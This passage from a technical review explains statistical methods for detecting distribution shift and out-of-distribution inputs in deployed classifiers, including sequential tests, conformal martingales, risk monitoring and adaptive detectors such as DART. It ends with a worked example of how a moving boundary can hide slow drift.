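F(z) is the share of values at or below z. Running K tests gives K chances of a false alarm, so the system raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K. This correction requires fairly few extra inputs. For a bell curve whose mean moves by half a standard deviation, the gap Z is about 0.20. With a large reference set and α = 0.05, the gap typically reaches the critical value after about 47 new inputs for a single test, 77 if the shift appears in one of ten tests, and 136 if it appears in one of a thousand.

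Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Most were noise or changes such as rotation, but some were adversarial attacks or missing classes. The table shows how often the softmax method detected the shifts.

| New inputs | Small shifts | Medium shifts | Large shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 14% | 32% |
| 100 | 14% | 38% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 66% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 76% | 100% |

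The faintest noise was detected in only 10% of runs even with 10,000 images, probably because it barely changed the classifier's outputs. That matters little to someone worried about wrong predictions, but an engineer checking for a failing sensor would miss the fault.

Group tests can also detect differences that require no action. The softmax method found a shift between the official MNIST training and test sets, which are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, and a separate test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference did not harm the classifier.

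To estimate how much drift harms a deployed model's accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. A person then labels the inputs it most confidently classifies as new, and the engineer checks the deployed model's accuracy on them. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. Because the selected images are those that differ most from the old ones, the check may exaggerate the harm when most of the new inputs are ordinary.

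These experiments compared one fixed old set with one fixed new set. Rabanser and colleagues left streams to future work, since neighbouring inputs in a stream are often correlated. They also found that shifts affecting only 10% of the images were hard to detect, and suggested outlier detection for such cases.

### Testing only for a change for the worse

*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (Kamulete, 2022) presents D-SOS, a test that raises an alarm only if the new data are substantively worse than the old, whereas an ordinary two-sample test raises one if they differ. D-SOS gives each input an outlier score and compares how many old and new inputs score above each of a range of thresholds. The highest thresholds count most, so differences among ordinary inputs have little effect.

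Whether a test set is worse than the training set depends on the score, which can measure unfamiliarity, prediction error or the model's uncertainty. One demonstration randomly split a dataset of 150 iris flowers from three species into training and test sets. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart found a difference (p-value of about 0.004), but D-SOS tests based on density, prediction error and uncertainty gave no strong sign that the test set was worse.

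In another split, the test set contained the flowers from the densest parts of the data. As expected, the density score gave no alarm, but the scores for prediction error and uncertainty suggested that these flowers were harder to classify. An engineer who runs D-SOS with only a density score would miss this. Two of the species overlap in a dense region, so flowers there are typical but easy to confuse.

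### Sequential tests

A monitoring system has to test repeatedly, which raises the risk of false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, run on fresh data every day for 60 days, has a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm if nothing changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) makes this objection to Kamulete's procedure, which suits a single test, such as one at the end of a year, but not continuous monitoring. Dividing the permitted error rate among all the tests restores the limit on false alarms, but the tests then detect real changes much later.

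Conformal test martingales avoid the problem by accumulating evidence as if it were a gambler's winnings. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the idea as gambling against the uniform distribution of conformal p-values. If the stream is exchangeable, each new p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier ones were. A gambler starts with a capital of 1, chooses a bet before each input and multiplies the capital by h(p) once the p-value is known. One simple family of bets is:

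h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5), with ε = −1, 0 or 1

Choosing ε = −1 makes a profit when p-values are small, which means inputs are more unusual than before. The average of h(p) is 1 when p is uniform, so the gambler cannot expect a profit unless something has changed. If nothing has changed, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the capital ever reaches c times its starting value to 1/c. An alarm set at 100 times the starting capital therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the system runs.

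In the bell-curve example, suppose the score is the input itself, the calibration set is large and the mean jumps to 0.5. A gambler who always chooses ε = −1 then gains about 10% per input and typically reaches a capital of 100 after about 50 inputs. Before the jump, the same bets lose over 4% per input. If the jump comes after 100 ordinary inputs, about 1% of the capital is left, and the gambler needs nearly 50 extra inputs to recover the loss.

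Practical versions therefore spread the capital over several betting strategies. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure in effect starts a new gambler at every input and adds up their capital. Its guarantee is weaker because it limits only how often false alarms occur. With an alarm threshold of c, a false alarm takes at least c inputs on average.

#### Ignoring mild covariate shift

An ordinary conformal martingale eventually raises an alarm for harmless changes too. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines the martingale with the weights described earlier for correcting calibration sets. It runs two martingales. The first scores only how far each input is from earlier inputs, and its growth triggers the weighting. The second scores prediction errors, so it needs the true label after each prediction. Once weighting begins, WATCH keeps its calibration set fixed and re-estimates the weights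 as inputs arrive.

If the weights are right and P(y|x) has not changed, the weighted p-values are uniform and the error martingale stays low. If the error martingale raises an alarm, either the weights can't correct the covariate shift or P(y|x) has changed. WATCH attributes the alarm to severe covariate shift if the input martingale has also grown, and to concept drift otherwise.

Prinster and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 pictures, using a separate stream for each severity level of brightening. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm at level 1, where over half the pictures were unaltered. The weighted martingale raised no alarm at level 1 or at level 3, where 40% were unaltered, but it did at level 5, where 30% were. The false alarm guarantee assumes that the inputs settle into one new distribution, so it doesn't strictly cover a mean that moves every day.

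### Tracking the deployed model's errors

Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the model's errors directly. Their method compares the original error rate with the running risk, which is the average expected loss over all t inputs since deployment:

R_t = (1/t) · Σᵢ (expected loss on input i)

The system computes an upper confidence bound U on the original risk from labelled data. As new labels arrive, it updates a lower confidence bound L_t on the running risk, designed to hold at every t simultaneously. It raises an alarm when L_t > U + ε, where ε is the increase in risk that users will tolerate. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit even if the distribution keeps changing, as long as the inputs are independent and the loss is bounded.

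In one of their simulations, the share of one class rose from 25% to 85%, by ten percentage points after every 200 inputs, and the test consistently detected the increase in risk. This is a change in class frequencies, not covariate shift. To test the method under covariate shift, they added fog of three strengths to CIFAR-10 pictures. The model gave a set of possible labels for each picture, and only the strongest fog consistently made these sets miss the correct label too often.

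The average error rate since deployment reacts slowly to gradual change. If the error rate rises steadily from deployment, the average rises half as fast, so it has gone up by only five points when the current rate has gone up by ten. A long stable period delays detection further. If the error rate is 5% for 300 days and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 100 days to reach 10%. Starting a new test at every time step reduces this delay, but it again limits only how often false alarms occur, not the probability of ever having one.

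In the comparison by Prinster and colleagues, conformal martingales detected harmful concept drift over three times as fast as the running-risk test. On medical spending data, the average delay was about 116 inputs for the martingales and 537 for the running-risk test. The advantage of the running-risk test is that its alarm means the loss has actually increased. On a harmless shift in the same dataset, an ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though the prediction sets contained the right answer more often than before.

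Because labels are often late or expensive, *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) defines an alarm that uses only the inputs and tracks how many of them exceed a threshold. Like any method based on inputs alone, it can miss concept drift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests whether the running risk has risen too far and aims to shorten the time to a correct alarm. Prediction-powered methods in general combine a few true labels with a model's predictions on many unlabelled inputs.

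### Detectors that adapt to the stream

After a system detects that the input population has shifted, it must still accept or reject each current input. Some detectors do this by adjusting their boundary as the stream changes.

#### Learning to adapt

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Meta OOD Learning For Continuously Adaptive OOD Detection*, define continuous shift as a sequence of distributions, each within a small distance of the next, and note that the steps can add up to a large change. Their method, MOL, trains the network on simulated sequences of this kind before deployment, so that a few updates are enough later. After deployment, it receives a small set of typical but unlabelled inputs at each step. It updates the last part of the network to bring their outputs closer to those of the training inputs, while still training on the original labelled data. It also generates artificial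 outliers at the edges of the classes in feature space and trains the energy score to reject them.

Among the adaptive detectors described here, MOL had the most direct test on gradual change. In a sequence based on CIFAR-10, corruption rises from severity 1 to 5, falls back to 1 and then changes type. The researchers tested MOL on ten randomly sampled steps, so consecutive test steps may have differed by more than one severity level. With 100 images for adaptation, MOL had an AUROC of 0.706 for rejecting new classes under the same corruptions, compared with 0.571 for an energy detector that did not adapt. Accuracy on known classes was 64.1% for MOL and 38.5% without adaptation.

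In another test, researchers trained MOL on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60°, then tested it on digits rotated from 120° to 174° in steps of 6°. MOL detected new classes very well, separating the digits from letters and photographs with an average AUROC of 0.977, but the network classified only 35.6% of the digits correctly. Part of the problem is that a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so the rotation isn't purely covariate shift.

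MOL also assumes that all the inputs it adapts to are in-distribution. In a real stream, someone would first have to remove the outliers, which is the detector's task.

#### Learning from the outliers that occur

In *Continual Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024) observe that a deployed system receives particular kinds of outlier. A chest X-ray system is much more likely to receive a badly positioned scan than a photograph of the sea. Their detector therefore learns from the unusual inputs it receives, using its own earlier decisions as labels.

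The detector first scores an input by its average distance to the nearest training inputs, with distances rescaled as in the Mahalanobis score. As it labels deployment inputs as outliers, it subtracts a similar distance to those outliers, so inputs that resemble them score as more unusual. It gives this second distance little weight while there are few outliers, and later shifts to an ordinary classifier trained on the accumulated labels. In two experiments, a deployment set with only ten real outliers improved detection far more than training on 50,000 miscellaneous images.

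The same researchers tested the method on medical images in *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). In the chest X-ray test, the detector received ten batches of 50 scans, 20% of which showed disease and counted as outliers. Its FPR@95 averaged 34.9% over time, compared with 53.8% for a Mahalanobis detector that did not adapt.

In both studies, the detector learned more about its outliers, but the typical scans came from the same source throughout, so the experiments did not test slow drift in those scans. If drift from a new scanner pushed healthy scans past the threshold, the detector would label them as outliers, learn from those labels and reject similar scans more firmly.

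#### DART

In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed DART for streams in which the same covariate shift affects both known and new classes. Fog, for instance, changes how both familiar and unfamiliar vehicles look. The researchers found that the two groups remain largely separable along a line in feature space, but that the line moves as conditions change.

DART follows it with two prototypes, which are running averages of the features of inputs it considers typical and of those it considers outliers. For an input at distance d_in from the typical prototype and d_out from the outlier prototype, the score is:

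score = 1 − d_in / (d_in + d_out)

DART splits the first batch using MSP. For each later batch, it computes the scores, finds the cut-off that best divides the batch into two groups, leaves out extreme inputs and averages the features of each group. It then moves each prototype part of the way towards the new average:

new prototype = α · old prototype + (1 − α) · batch average

DART repeats this at several layers of the network and averages the scores, because blur and noise degrade the features at different layers. It doesn't need labels or training data.

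On ImageNet with 15 types of corruption, DART had an average AUROC of 0.891 for rejecting new classes, compared with 0.800 for ODIN, the next best method. DART also reduced FPR@95 from 59.3% to 19.2%. The AUROC of ViM, which relies on statistics from the training set, fell from 0.876 on uncorrupted images to 0.303 on corrupted ones. DART's gain varied between datasets, and its AUROC was only 0.666 on ImageNet-O, a set of images that are particularly hard for classifiers. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the adaptive method OODD had a higher average AUROC than DART (0.836 against 0.777), although DART had a slightly lower FPR@95.

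The main experiments do not test slow drift. All corruptions were at severity 5, the highest level, and half of each batch consisted of outliers. Another experiment changed the type of corruption during the stream, but abruptly, from one segment to the next. DART stayed accurate after the switch, so it can recover from sudden changes. Small steps might be easier to follow, but they also allow errors to build up without a sudden change that would reveal them.

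DART also depends on the mix of inputs in each batch. It divides every batch into two groups, even if the batch contains no outliers, so it could start to treat the less common typical inputs as outliers. Lee, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that very unbalanced batches can destabilise the prototypes, but report that tracking still works with 1% outliers once DART has found a good starting position.

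### What a moving boundary can hide

An adaptive boundary can follow drift so closely that it never reveals how far the inputs have moved. Suppose a detector starts with the band of ±1.96 from the bell-curve example. The mean of the inputs then rises by 0.05 standard deviations a day, and each morning the detector re-centres the band on the average of the inputs from the previous 19 days. Those inputs are ten days old on average, so after the first few weeks the centre stays 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 standard deviations behind the current mean.

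Suppose also that the deployed model gets 5% of inputs inside the original band wrong and 40% of inputs outside it.

| Day | Mean | Centre of moving band | Rejected by moving band | Errors among accepted inputs | Rejected by fixed band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0% | 5% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.9% | 9% | 17.0% |
| 40 | 2 | 1.5 | 7.9% | 22% | 51.6% |
| 60 | 3 | 2.5 | 7.9% | 35% | 85.1% |

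The share of inputs rejected rises slightly at first and then stays the same, while the error rate among accepted inputs increases sevenfold. On day 60, the band runs from 0.54 to 4.46. The detector therefore rejects an input of 0, the most typical training input, and accepts an input of 4, which it would have rejected on the first day. If inputs from a new class had appeared at 4 throughout, the detector would have rejected them at first but accepted them by day 60.

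The band still follows the drift even if the detector averages only the accepted inputs to keep outliers from pulling the band along. The lag grows to about 0.68, and the detector rejects about 10.5% of inputs a day. The band fails to keep up only if the mean moves by more than about 0.2 standard deviations a day, so it absorbs the slowest drift most easily.

Running averages like DART's also lag behind drift. With α = 0.9, for example, the prototypes used to score a steadily drifting stream are ten batches behind it, the same lag as in the 19-day window.

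### Fixed references, labels and limits

One safeguard is to keep the original reference set and compare each day's inputs with it as well. With 1,000 inputs a day, the daily average in the example has a standard error of about 0.03, so the drift is detectable within a few days. The moving band can identify inputs that are unusual for that day, while the original reference set shows how far the day's inputs are from the training data.

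Some adaptive methods already include a fixed reference. DART, for example, periodically checks that its two prototypes have not swapped places by comparing them with the inputs that the unchanged classifier is confident about. Without this check, detection failed badly under one type of noise. The check corrects a swap, but it does not limit how far both prototypes can move together, and it relies on MSP, which also becomes less reliable under severe corruption.

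Comparing inputs with a fixed reference can show that they have drifted, but labels are needed to tell whether the drift is causing more errors. If a person in the example labelled 20 randomly chosen accepted inputs a day, they would find about 30 errors among 140 inputs in the week around day 40, compared with 7 in a week at the start. Labelling only rejected inputs would miss this increase, because the additional errors are among the accepted ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method could use these labels to raise an alarm while limiting the false alarm rate, preferably in the version that keeps starting new tests.

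Engineers can also limit how far the boundary can move in total. If the centre of the band can move at most 1 from its original position, it stops on day 30. The share of inputs rejected then rises to 17.0% by day 40 and 51.6% by day 60, which makes the drift visible. On day 60, the model would still get about 29% of the accepted inputs wrong, because most of the inputs inside the halted band would lie outside the original one. If the model handled the new inputs well, the same limit would mostly discard correct predictions. The right limit therefore depends on how the model's error rate changes as the inputs move, which engineers can estimate from the labelled inputs.
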